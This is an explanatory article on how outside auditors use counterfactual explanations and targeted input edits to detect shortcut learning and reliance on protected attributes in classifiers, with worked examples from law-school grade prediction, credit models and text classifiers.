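# Using counterfactual explanations to find shortcuts and protected-attribute reliance in other people's classifiers

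## What a counterfactual audit of someone else's classifier is

A counterfactual audit tests a classifier by editing its inputs and recording how its outputs change. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into "cat" or "dog", or loan applications into "approve" or "refuse". Most modern classifiers learned from a large set of labelled examples, called training data, and nobody wrote down the rules they follow, so a classifier can be mostly correct for reasons that its users would reject if they knew them. An auditor who suspects that a lender's classifier uses the applicant's age can test this by submitting the same application twice with only the date of birth changed.

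*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of auditor. Internal auditors belong to the organisation under audit, external auditors are outsiders it hires, and third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, are outsiders it has not hired. Third parties usually have the least access. Many can only submit inputs and read the outputs, as any customer can.

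### Scores, shortcuts and protected attributes

Most classifiers compute a score, often between 0 and 1, for how strongly the input points to a category, then use a decision threshold to turn that score into a label. If a lender approves every application that scores 0.60 or more, an applicant at 0.59 and an applicant at 0.10 receive the same refusal. Some services return the score, and others return only the label.

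A feature is any property of the input, such as a column in a table, a word, or the colour of a background. A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of a program that must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Photographs of waterbirds tend to have water in them, so water predicts the label, although a landbird in front of a lake is still a landbird. A spurious feature is a shortcut when a trained classifier uses it. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) describes a well-known case in which a classifier mistook a husky for a wolf because there was snow behind it.

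The same survey distinguishes spurious correlations that exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water, from those created by data collection, such as a photographer's signature on every waterbird picture in a dataset. This distinction matters for an outsider, who can guess from general knowledge that a bird classifier might use the background, but may never have seen the only dataset where the signature matters. Standard accuracy cannot detect a shortcut when the test set has the same bias as the training data, but changing the suspect property can, according to *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026).

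A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that law or ethics restricts using to make decisions. A proxy is a permitted feature that carries information about a protected attribute, as a first name does about sex or a postcode often does about race. Deleting the "sex" field from a job application does little to keep a classifier from relying on sex if the first name stays on it.

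### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input, as close to the original as possible, that gets a different answer from the classifier. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who earns $20,000 a year and cannot get a loan. She would have been eligible if she had earned $35,000.

In the literature, a counterfactual explanation is expected to be valid, small and plausible. It is valid if the change it describes alters the classifier's answer, small if it changes few features or moves the input only a short distance, and plausible if the changed input could occur in reality. *NICE* (2021) gives an example of an implausible explanation, in which a refused applicant would have to wait until the age of 140. In images, a search that ignores plausibility tends to produce an adversarial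 example, an alteration that people cannot see or interpret.

These requirements are in tension. *counterfactuals* (2023), which describes a software package of that name, notes that an input very close to the original tends to get a similar prediction, so keeping the change small makes validity harder to achieve. There is also no neutral definition of "close". Amgoud and Cooper show that a method that looks for the fewest changed features and one that minimises a distance can return different explanations for the same decision. Suppose that either a modest rise in income or a change to the sex on her form would have got Alice her loan. An auditor whose search returns only the closest change may see the income change and miss the sex change.

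Much of this literature also differs from an audit in its aim, which is to advise people like Alice. Good advice does not tell anyone to change race or country of origin, so Verma and colleagues say that a recommended counterfactual should never change such features. Amgoud and Cooper list "fairness", meaning that the explanation does not mention protected features, among the properties that others have proposed. This restriction is sensible for advice but would defeat an audit, because an explainer that follows it can never reveal the reliance that the auditor is looking for. The auditor has to turn the restriction off, which may not be possible when the classifier's operator supplies the explanations.

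### Open-ended search and targeted tests

In an open-ended search, the auditor looks for any small change that alters the classifier's answer, without naming the feature beforehand. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives an example with a classifier for smiling faces. To get the classifier to call an unsmiling face smiling, the search left the expression unchanged and made a watermark on the picture more opaque.

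A targeted test changes one feature chosen beforehand and records how the answer changes. Such tests were used on people before they were used on software. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, cites a study by Moss-Racusin and colleagues in which faculty members assessed identical résumés for a laboratory manager post, some under the name John and some under Jennifer, and favoured John. The result is easy to interpret because the experimenters chose the change, but a targeted test can only detect the effects of features that someone thought to test.

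*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent instructed to propose hypotheses about a classifier's biases, test each one against the classifier's confidence scores, and revise the list.

With either approach, the auditor can watch the label or the score, and the two can lead to different conclusions. For the lender with the threshold of 0.60, an edit that moves one applicant from 0.61 to 0.59 changes the label, though the score barely changes. An edit that moves another applicant from 0.95 to 0.65 leaves the label the same, though the feature clearly has a large effect on the score. *Explaining in Style* (2021), which presents a method for image classifiers, counts a change of score alone as an explanation, such as that the probability of "cat" would fall by 10% if the pupils were larger. The label is closer to what happens to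 a person, but the score is more sensitive to the classifier's reliance on a feature. A feature that changes only the score for one applicant may change the outcome for another who is nearer the threshold.

### What each level of access permits

Which edits an auditor can find depends on what the auditor can see of the classifier.

| Access | What the auditor sees | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
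| Labels | The category only | Targeted tests; open-ended search by trial and error, with no sign of progress until the label flips |
| Scores | The number behind the label | Targeted tests that measure the size of an effect; searches that follow the score towards the threshold |
| Gradients | How the score responds to tiny changes in every part of the input | Efficient open-ended search, including a generator (a model that produces the edited images or text) that follows the gradients |
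| Weights | The whole model | All of the above; exact search in simple models; study of the model's internal workings |
| Training data | The examples the classifier learned from | Help in keeping edits plausible, and hints about which features to test |

The first two rows together make up query access. Of the 29 methods that Verma and colleagues compare, ten need only the classifier's predictions, nine need gradients, eight need the complete model, and two work with either predictions or gradients. Those that need the complete model mostly suit simple classifiers such as linear models and decision trees.

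An outsider who can query a classifier still lacks its training data. Three of the ten prediction-only methods need that data because they keep their counterfactuals plausible by staying close to existing training examples or reusing them. The *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) assumes no access to training data and leaves out a step that depends on it. An outsider can sometimes substitute public data of the same kind, but it may differ from the data the classifier learned from.

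An auditor who can see only a classifier's scores can still estimate its gradients. *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (2024) does this by adding random noise to an input many times and observing how the outputs vary. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) call such estimates inefficient, since anyone with the weights can easily get more precise gradients. They mention that an auditor can also develop an input on a surrogate model, which is open to inspection, and then try it on the closed one. They also suggest that a developer could let auditors run computations on a model remotely without being able to copy it, which would give them gradients without the weights. According to *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024), query-only methods for images get a much weaker signal from the classifier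 and so tend to introduce irrelevant changes.

The phrase "black box" can mislead readers of this literature. Auditors use it for a system that they can only query, but many machine learning papers use it for any model whose reasoning is hard to follow, including models whose gradients they use freely. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues, 2020) requires a classifier that supplies class probabilities and a gradient. *Explaining in Style* calls deep networks black boxes but builds the classifier into the training of its image generator. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) calls its method "completely black-box" because it needs only inputs and predictions from the classifier, but the method first adapts the image generator to the full set of images on which the classifier trained.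 A journalist testing a commercial service could not follow that procedure as written.

### The contrast with saliency maps

The most common alternative, the saliency map, also uses gradients. It is a heatmap laid over an image to mark the regions that weigh most in the classifier's answer. It shows where the important pixels are, but not which property of them matters or what would happen if that property changed. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) demonstrates this with two classifiers, one for pointy noses and one for big noses. Both maps highlight the nose, so a reader cannot tell from them that the classifiers respond to different things. Saliency maps work even less well for overall colour and contrast because, as *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) observes, these properties do not belong to any particular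 pixels.

Saliency maps can still catch a shortcut that sits in one place. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, trains a classifier on pictures in which a white square in the corner goes with the label "automobile". On test images with the square, the most intense point of the map fell inside it 96% of the time with one technique and 100% with another. The textbook adds that this works only if you know to check. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested that condition with 200 participants, who saw either a saliency map, one of two other kinds of explanation, or predictions alone. None of the explanations was effective in exposing the spurious feature to participants who had not been warned about it. The study did not include counterfactual explanations, so it provides no evidence that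 they would have done better.

### From an edit to a conclusion

Suppose an auditor uses a generator to replace the sea with a meadow in a photograph of a gull, and the classifier's label changes from "waterbird" to "landbird". This counts as evidence of a shortcut only if the edit changed nothing but the background, the classifier responded to that change, it would respond the same way to other real photographs, and the background is an improper basis for the task.

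The edit is the easiest step to get wrong. An image generator that adds a meadow behind a waterbird may also make the light on the feathers warmer or blur the webbed feet, and the auditor may not notice these changes. Tabular data is safer because changing one cell leaves the others unchanged, but the edited row may describe a person who could not exist.

Even a clean edit leaves some doubt about what changed the score and which system the result describes. If the gull's score was already close to the threshold, almost any change to the image might have pushed it across, so a sensible control is to run the photograph through the generator without asking for a new background. If the auditor found the edit using a surrogate model, the result applies only to the surrogate until the auditor tests the same image on the real classifier. Cen and Alur consider it a major strength of query access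 that what an auditor learns by querying a system is definitely evidence about that system. But it is evidence about the system as a whole, because, as Casper and colleagues point out, a query cannot separate the model from any filters the operator has placed around it.

A result from one gull is only anecdotal, so the next step is to test many inputs. Adebayo and colleagues take inputs that lack the suspect feature and that the classifier does not already assign to the associated category, add the feature, and measure the share that switch to that category. They treat a classifier as reliant on the feature if the share exceeds 85%, and as normal if it stays below 10% for every feature and category they test. Those cut-offs suit classifiers that the experimenters had deliberately made faulty, and a commercial product may well fall between them. The share also depends on which photographs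 the auditor collected. Casper and colleagues stress that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but cannot rule one out without further assumptions.

Whether it is improper to use the background depends on the task, not on how the classifier responds to the edit. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses the same birds as an example. If the aim were to sort pictures by habitat, the water would be the relevant feature and the bird's shape the spurious one, even though the same classifier would respond to the edit in the same way. Adebayo and colleagues likewise leave it to people who know the field to decide what is spurious. Protected attributes also have to be judged by the task. Verma and colleagues write that a model has an inherent bias if changing a legally sensitive feature changes its prediction. That is a reasonable presumption for a loan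 but too broad as a general rule, since a program that estimates the risk of heart disease ought to give different answers for a patient of 30 and a patient of 70. More queries would measure more exactly how much the classifier uses age, but they would not settle whether it should.

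## The smallest change that alters a law school grade prediction

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, trained a small neural network on a dataset of law students' records. The network predicts a student's average first-year grade from their grade-point average (GPA) before law school, their score on the LSAT entrance exam, and their race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for Black. Fairness researchers often use this dataset because models trained on it tend to be biased against Black people, so Wachter and colleagues expected some of their counterfactuals to reveal that bias.

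The network outputs a number rather than a category, on a scale where 0 is the average. A counterfactual here is a changed record that brings the prediction to 0, which means lowering it for students whose prediction is above average.

The researchers built the network and had its weights, so this was not an outsider's audit. But by querying the network, an outsider could check everything that their counterfactuals prove about race.

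### The search and its distance

The search looks for a new record x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the student's real record, f(x′) is the prediction for the new record, y′ is the target (here 0), and d is a measure of distance. The first term is large when the prediction misses the target, and the second is large when the record has moved far. The search finds the best x′ for one value of λ, raises λ, and repeats until the prediction is close enough to the target. It follows the network's gradients, with the same kind of optimiser that people use to train networks. Such a search can get stuck at a record that beats its neighbours but is not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result.

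They tried three distances. The simplest adds up the squared differences in raw units, so that one GPA point counts as much as one LSAT point, although LSAT scores vary far more. Another divides each squared difference by the standard deviation of the feature. The distance they recommend as a first choice adds up absolute differences and divides each by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

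d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD of a feature is the median of how far each person's value is from the feature's median. If five students scored 28, 33, 36, 39 and 48 on the LSAT, the median is 36, the differences from it are 8, 3, 0, 3 and 12, and the MAD is 3. Changing a student's LSAT score by three points therefore adds 1 to the distance between the student and the counterfactual. Using absolute rather than squared differences favours counterfactuals that change few features.

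### Five students under three distances

At first the search treated race as an ordinary number and returned meaningless values such as 0.3 and −0.4. So Wachter and colleagues ran it twice, once with race fixed at white and once at Black, and kept the closer result. The table lists the GPA and LSAT score for each result, and lists race only where it changed.

| Student | Prediction | Real record | Raw squared distance | Scaled by standard deviation | Scaled by MAD |
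|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 3.1, 39.0, white | 1.5, 38.4 | 3.0, 34.0 | 3.1, 34.0 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 3.7, 48.0, white | −1.6, 45.9 | 3.5, 33.1 | 3.7, 32.4 |
| 3 | −0.77 | 3.3, 28.0, Black | 5.3, 28.9, white | 3.4, 33.4, white | 3.3, 33.5, white |
| 4 | −0.83 | 2.4, 28.5, Black | 4.8, 29.4, white | 2.6, 35.7, white | 2.4, 35.8, white |
| 5 | −0.57 | 2.7, 18.3, white | 8.4, 20.6 | 2.9, 34.1 | 2.7, 34.9 |

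The counterfactuals change race for both Black students under every distance, and never for a white student. According to the last column, student 3 would have had an average prediction with an LSAT score of 33.5 and "white" in the race column. The other changes depend heavily on the distance. The unscaled distance produces impossible GPAs of 8.4 for student 5 and −1.6 for student 2. Scaling by standard deviation keeps GPAs realistic, and scaling by MAD leaves them unchanged.

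The contrast between Black and white students is weaker evidence than it looks. Student 5 is white and below average, so if the network predicts higher grades for white students, changing this student's race would move the prediction further from the target. For student 2, the search with the raw distance seems to have gone wrong. Before the researchers fixed race at 0 or 1, it returned a GPA of 3.5, an LSAT score of 47.9 and a race of 0.9, at a squared distance of only 0.86 from the real record. Rounding race up to 1 would make that about 1.05. The published counterfactual, which keeps the student white, is at a squared distance of 32.5. Unless the prediction changes sharply as race goes from 0.9 to 1, there should have been a much closer counterfactual that changed this student's race to Black.

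The MAD also fails for the kind of feature an auditor cares about. If more than half of the people in the data share one value of a yes/no feature, that value is the median, most people are at distance 0 from it, and the MAD is 0, so the formula divides by zero. This happens with race, as coded here, whenever most people in the data are white. The paper does not report what weight race received. If a programmer replaces the zero with a tiny number, changing race adds an enormous amount to the distance, and the search will avoid that change even if the network relies heavily on race.

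### What a changed race proves

Suppose that the search has found the closest record that reaches the target, and that this record changes race, as it does for student 3 in the last column. Changing race back to Black while leaving the LSAT score at 33.5 gives a record closer to the real one, because every change adds to the distance. If this closer record also reached the target, the search would have returned it instead, so it must miss the target. The two records differ only in race but get different predictions, so the network's prediction must depend on race.

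The argument also works if the search only gets close to the target prediction. For a given λ, the restored record is closer to the original, so the search would have returned it unless its prediction missed the target by more than the reported record's did. The two predictions must therefore differ.

Wachter and colleagues conclude that the individual's treatment depends on race. Their proof applies at an LSAT score of 33.5, but Student 3 actually scored 28.0. A network could ignore race for everyone who scores below 30 and lower its predictions for Black students who score above that. Student 3 would then get the same prediction as a white student with the same record, but the closest counterfactual might still change both the LSAT score and race. Race would affect how much the student had to improve to reach the average, but not the current prediction. To test whether race affects the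 current prediction, an auditor can submit the real record with only race changed. A counterfactual that changes only race is equivalent to this test.

None of this proves illegal discrimination. As Wachter and colleagues note, there may be a justification for using a protected attribute.

### Why an unchanged race proves nothing

A counterfactual that leaves a protected attribute unchanged does not show that the classifier ignores that attribute. For example, a lender might calculate a score as 0.1 × income in thousands, plus 1 if the applicant is male, and approve anyone who scores at least 4. A woman who earns 35,000 scores 3.5. She would score 4.0 with 5,000 more income and 4.5 if she were a man, so either change would get her the loan.

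The distance weights determine whether the search returns the change in sex or the change in income. Suppose changing sex adds 1 to the distance, and changing income adds the difference divided by the MAD of income. If that MAD is 10,000, the extra 5,000 of income adds 0.5, so the search returns income. If it is 4,000, the same 5,000 adds 1.25, so the search returns sex. In both cases, the lender requires men to earn 30,000 and women 40,000.

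*Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) describes the general problem that a counterfactual mentions only some of the relevant factors, so it can be true and still hide an unfair bias. Wachter and colleagues suggest providing several different counterfactuals, which the random starting points can supply. This makes sex more likely to appear in at least one of them, but doesn't guarantee it. Wachter and colleagues also expect large-scale statistical analysis to be better than explanations of individual decisions at uncovering systematic bias.

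### When the search misses the closest record

The proof assumed that the search had found the closest record, and student 2's case suggests that it sometimes doesn't. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reports that most practical methods are heuristics, which usually return a valid counterfactual but don't guarantee that it is the closest.

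There are mathematical reasons for this. Fast exact methods exist for decision trees and simple linear classifiers. For ensembles of decision trees, and for neural networks built from ReLU units (a common type), finding the closest counterfactual is NP-hard, so no method can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, unless P = NP (an open question). Approximation does not help in general. Artelt and colleagues prove that, for yes/no inputs, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to bring the quantity that Wachter's search minimises within even an exponentially large factor of its lowest value, unless P = NP. Amgoud and Cooper show that it is also hard to check whether a given counterfactual is minimal, even if the classifier is a logical formula that the auditor knows completely.

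These results concern the worst case and leave the question largely open for continuous features. For a network with three inputs, an auditor could simply try a fine grid of values.

An auditor does not need the closest record. They can take any counterfactual the search returns, restore each changed feature in turn while leaving the others changed, and query the model again. For student 3 this takes two queries, one with race restored to Black and the LSAT score still at 33.5, and one with the LSAT score restored to 28.0 and race still white. If the prediction changes when only race is restored, it depends on race for that record, even if the search was poor.

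This test can fail if the auditor sees only labels. Suppose a careless search finds that the woman earning 35,000 would get the loan as a man earning 40,000. That record scores 5. Restoring her sex lowers the score to 4, and restoring her income instead lowers it to 4.5. Both are still approvals, so neither change looks necessary. If the auditor discards the change of sex, only the harmless-looking change of income is left. It is better to restore the permitted features first, keeping each one restored if the label stays the same, and to restore the protected attribute last. With her income back at 35,000, changing "male" back to "female" turns the approval into a refusal. The order doesn't matter for an auditor who sees scores, because restoring her sex visibly lowers the score from 5 to 4.

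### Models that never see the protected attribute

If a model has no column for sex or race, an auditor has no sex or race value to restore in the counterfactual. The auditor can still check whether the changes that get people accepted involve proxies for sex or race, and whether those changes differ between groups.

In *PreCoF*, Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023) start with models that have the protected attribute as an input, and count the rejected people for whom changing that attribute alone reverses the decision. With a model that predicts who will pass the bar exam, 45 rejected people in the test set would have had a favourable prediction if they had been white, and 3 if they had not been white.

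They then removed race from the data and retrained the model, setting the race labels aside to compare the groups. For each rejected person, their method changes one remaining feature at a time, trying the deciles of a numerical feature or up to ten common categories of a categorical one, and records whether any of these values reverses the decision. The PreCoF score of a feature is the share of rejected people in the protected group for whom changing that feature alone reverses the decision, minus the same share in the other group. If changing height would reverse the decision for 100 of 100 rejected women and 10 of 100 rejected men, height scores 90%.

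A toy example in the paper shows how this differs from looking for correlations. A rule fails every pupil who attends School 2 or has a low IQ. It fails four girls, all of whom would pass if they changed school, and three boys, only one of whom would. School therefore scores 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The pupils' hobbies correlate more closely with sex than their schools do, but hobby scores 0 because the rule does not use it. One limitation is that the method finds no explanation for a boy who both attends School 2 and has a low IQ, because no single change would let him pass.

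Goethals and colleagues deliberately ignore whether a counterfactual is plausible. If all the men in a dataset were tall and all the women short, a search restricted to realistic people could never find that a woman would have got the job if she were taller, which is what an auditor needs to know.

A model trained without sex on Adult, a standard dataset from the 1994 US census, predicted who earned more than $50,000. Marital status had the highest score. Changing relationship status to "husband", which only men in the data have, also reversed the prediction much more often for women than for men. In a dataset of school pupils, removing sex widened the gap between boys' and girls' rates of favourable predictions from 4.3 to 11.5 percentage points. This happened because girls, who did better than boys on average, more often attended the school with lower grades.

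The bar exam model shows that PreCoF scores can be hard to interpret. After race was removed, the LSAT was the only feature with a higher share among non-white people. Almost every other feature had a higher share among white people. Goethals and colleagues attribute this to rejected white people being closer to the threshold, so that a single change was more often enough. PreCoF scores thus depend on each group's distance from the threshold as well as on the features the model uses. Removing the LSAT as well cut the gap in favourable predictions from 14.3 to 7.5 percentage points and barely affected accuracy, but this does not show whether the LSAT is a fair measure of ability or a proxy for race.

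An outsider could calculate PreCoF scores with only query access to the classifier, but would need a large sample from each group and would have to know each person's group. Goethals and colleagues left out one well-known credit dataset because it contained too few rejected people.

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection*, Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023) use combinations of changes to test "fairness under unawareness", the practice of withholding protected attributes from a model in the hope of making it fair. They train a second classifier to predict a person's sex or race from the permitted features, generate 100 counterfactuals for each rejected person, and count how many the second classifier assigns to the other group. In their example, a bank refuses a woman researcher a loan. The search changes the length of her employment contract, her income and her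 regular transactions until the bank's model approves the loan, and the second classifier then classifies the new profile as a man's. On the Adult dataset, with one common type of model trained without sex as a feature, counterfactuals switched group at least 70 percentage points more often for rejected women than for rejected men.

A large difference, which Cornacchia and colleagues treat as a sign of bias, can have another cause. If a lender considered only income, and men in the data earned more, then any change that got a woman the loan would also make her profile look more like a man's. The difference would be large even though the lender used income only to judge whether applicants could repay. Such a rule might still put women at a disadvantage, but the lender would not be using income as a stand-in for sex.

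The result also depends on the auditor's tools. On a German credit dataset in which 69% of people are men, the second classifier guessed sex correctly 69% of the time, about as often as if it had always answered "male". On Adult, a model designed to reduce bias had a difference of 8 percentage points when the search created new profiles and 54 when it picked existing ones from the data. *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper by the same researchers, acknowledges that their count ignores how far each counterfactual is from the original, and proposes a measure that gives the closest ones more weight.

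*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a test for hiring software in which the auditor neutralises the proxies in an application and measures how the decision changes. The test needs only query access to the software.

### Comparing groups in credit models

Another kind of audit compares how much people from different groups would have to change to get credit. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (Cavus and Yardimci, 2026) made this comparison using five datasets, three types of model and three search methods. The gap between groups in the distance to approval differed significantly between search methods, but not between types of model. A search that returned the nearest person with a favourable prediction put a greater burden on the disadvantaged group, while one that evolved new records produced gaps close to zero. With only five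 datasets, the test might well have missed a real difference between types of model (p = 0.058 for distance).

Cavus and Yardimci recommend the evolutionary search as the most equitable way to advise applicants. For an auditor, their finding means that a gap near zero may be due to the search rather than the lender's model. They also held the protected attribute fixed, so their searches could not have returned changes of race like those in the LSAT table. In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) go further and train a search to give comparable counterfactuals to different groups. If a lender used such a search, differences between groups could disappear from its explanations without any change to the model.

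Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, avoid changing race on its own because an applicant with a different race but the same zip code may be unrealistic. Instead, they match each applicant with a real person from the other group who has similar finances and the same recorded outcome, then compare how much each feature contributed to the two predictions. On the German credit data, an ordinary neural network made the same decision for different reasons in about 68% of cases. With three methods designed to make outcomes fairer, the figure was about 90%. On 2024 US mortgage data, with race as the protected attribute, the models not trained for consistent reasoning scored between about 0.36 and 0.40 on a scale from 0 (the same reasoning) to 1 (opposite reasoning).

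This method reveals differences that comparing decisions alone would miss, but most outsiders could not use it because it requires gradients and training data. The matched people also differ in more than race, so even a model that treated both groups identically could score above 0.

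## Removing suspect words from text classifiers' inputs

Text is harder to edit cleanly than a table. Removing the word "never" from a sentence requires rewriting the sentence, which may also change its length, tone or meaning. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses language models to propose surface patterns that a text classifier may rely on and to edit those patterns out, then checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

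Their main experiment concerns natural language inference. The classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The researchers trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MNLI, a large crowdsourced collection of such pairs. Earlier work had established some of the shortcuts that models learn from MNLI, so the researchers could check whether their procedure rediscovered these.

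### Why a correlation is not yet a shortcut

Ravuru and Srivastava report an odds ratio of 2.86 between the label "contradiction" and hypotheses that contain any of 21 negation words, including "no", "not" and "didn't". Their tables show that the figure is for the whole list, although their introduction gives it for "never" alone. Of the pairs with one of these words in the hypothesis, 53% are contradictions, compared with roughly 28% of the other pairs, as calculated from the odds ratio. A likely reason is that negating the premise is an easy way to write a contradiction.

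Suppose that one classifier uses the meaning of both sentences, and another predicts "contradiction" whenever "never" appears. The first will also predict "contradiction" more often when the word is present, because more of those pairs really are contradictions. The odds ratio is calculated from the dataset alone, so it can't be used to distinguish the two classifiers. An auditor can distinguish them by rewording a contradiction to remove "never" while keeping it a contradiction. The probability of "contradiction" should then fall only for the second classifier.

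### How the procedure works

First, GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes superficial patterns that the task does not require. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code. On MNLI, this produced 625 candidates, of which 172 remained after duplicates and faulty code were removed.

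A statistical filter then tests whether each pattern is associated with each label, first on 70% of the examples and again on the other 30%. It keeps patterns with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 both times and selects the ten best based on how common they are and how well they predict the label. A further check uses examples that contain the pattern but have a different label from the usual one, such as an entailment with "never" in the hypothesis. A classifier that uses "never" as a shortcut should wrongly answer "contradiction" more often on these examples than on examples without the word. All ten patterns passed this check for both models.

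Finally, GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the relationship between the two sentences. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the intended label. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. Ravuru and Srivastava then measure how much the classifier's probability for the associated label changes. They count the pattern as a shortcut if the average fall exceeds 3 percentage points and is statistically significant at the 1% level.

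### What the edits showed

The edits confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Each model's confirmed patterns were the same in all three training runs. The table shows five of the ten patterns.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average fall (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | Yes | Yes |
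| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | No | No |

The falls appear to be BERT's, since RoBERTa's were under 3 points for the three patterns that only BERT used. The fourth row is the clearest evidence that a model does not necessarily rely on a correlation in its training data. Both models learned from the same dataset, where the pattern had an odds ratio of 5.39, but only BERT's answers depended on it.

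Ravuru and Srivastava draw the same lesson from the last row, where the pattern with the highest odds ratio is one that neither model seemed to use. This evidence is weaker because the test had only 27 distinct pairs and, by their own calculation, a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. The average fall was also larger than for two of the patterns they confirmed for BERT, so whether the models use this pattern remains undecided.

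On two sets of film reviews, the statistical filter selected lists of words such as "terrible" and "superb", with odds ratios averaging about 5. Thirteen of these lists occurred often enough to test, and removing them changed BERT's probabilities by less than 1 point on average, so none counted as a shortcut. The researchers expected this, since such words express the sentiment that the task measures. But a review that is still negative without "terrible" must contain other negative wording, which the classifier can use. The result shows that BERT, in one training run, did not depend on particular words.

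The third task was to detect toxic comments in CivilComments, a dataset with about 269,000 training examples. Seven of the ten selected patterns concerned race, religion, sexual orientation or topics such as racism and sexism, although nobody had told the system to look for protected attributes. A simpler method, which ranked single words by their association with toxicity, found only insults. The edits confirmed all ten patterns for both models, lowering the probability of "toxic" by 24 to 67 points.

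Those figures overstate the effect of each pattern. GPT-4o removes all the patterns in a comment together, so a comment with a racial term and an insult loses both, and the whole fall counts towards the racial term. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe each effect as an upper bound. In a stricter test on BERT that removed one pattern and kept the others, nine of the ten still passed. The largest fall was for derogatory terms such as "idiot", which are relevant to whether a comment is toxic.

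### What an outsider could run

An outsider with only query access can run just the last stage, the comparison of original and edited texts, and only if the classifier returns scores. Proposing patterns requires training texts, and the statistical filter also requires their labels. An outsider could instead collect public texts of the same kind, label them, and ask a language model for patterns. When Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the discovery stages with an open-weight model in place of GPT-4o, it proposed nine of the original ten patterns, and the run cost about $3.

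The filter would mainly lose patterns that come from how the training data was collected. Long hypotheses tend to be neutral in MNLI but may not be in sentence pairs from elsewhere, so the filter could discard a pattern that the classifier uses. An outside auditor could avoid this by looking for patterns that correlate with the classifier's own answers instead of the true labels. Length would then show up if the classifier used it and the texts varied enough, but so would every legitimate feature, leaving the auditor with more patterns to judge.

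If the service returns only labels, the auditor can do no more than count how many change. Even with full access, shortcuts based on topic or style are hard to express as a line of code.

### When the edit changes something else

One edit in the paper changed several things at once. In the original hypothesis, neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o rewrote this to say that the temples "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". The new version passed the code's check for negation words only because the list of 21 lacks "cannot". GPT-4o also deleted "all" twice from the premise. The edit understates BERT's reliance on negation if BERT treats "cannot" like "not", but it may overstate that reliance if deleting "all" affects the prediction.

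A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. Some failures were subtle, such as "never" becoming "rarely". These checks cover only the label and the pattern, however. *VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to study language models as judges, notes that a rewrite can pass its checks and still introduce other changes. Its analysis suggests that checks need not catch every error if the errors are small compared with the effect under study. For example, a small unintended change could explain a fall of 1 point but hardly a fall of 15.

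Another reason for caution is that Ravuru and Srivastava tested edits of training examples that carried the associated label. A classifier is likely to be confident about these already, so almost any rewording might lower its confidence. It is somewhat reassuring that rewording the film reviews barely changed the probabilities, but a direct control would be to reword the same texts while keeping the pattern.

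*RewardExplainer* (2026) is designed to limit side changes during the edit. A language model first quotes the words that show the feature, and the editor changes as little as possible outside them. The method also adds the feature to one text and removes it from another.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, accept that a language model asked to change one feature of a text will change others too, and they try to cancel out these side changes. They have the model rewrite its rewrite to restore the feature, then compare the two rewrites rather than the original and the first rewrite. They study reward models, which score a language model's responses, but the method would work for any classifier that returns scores.

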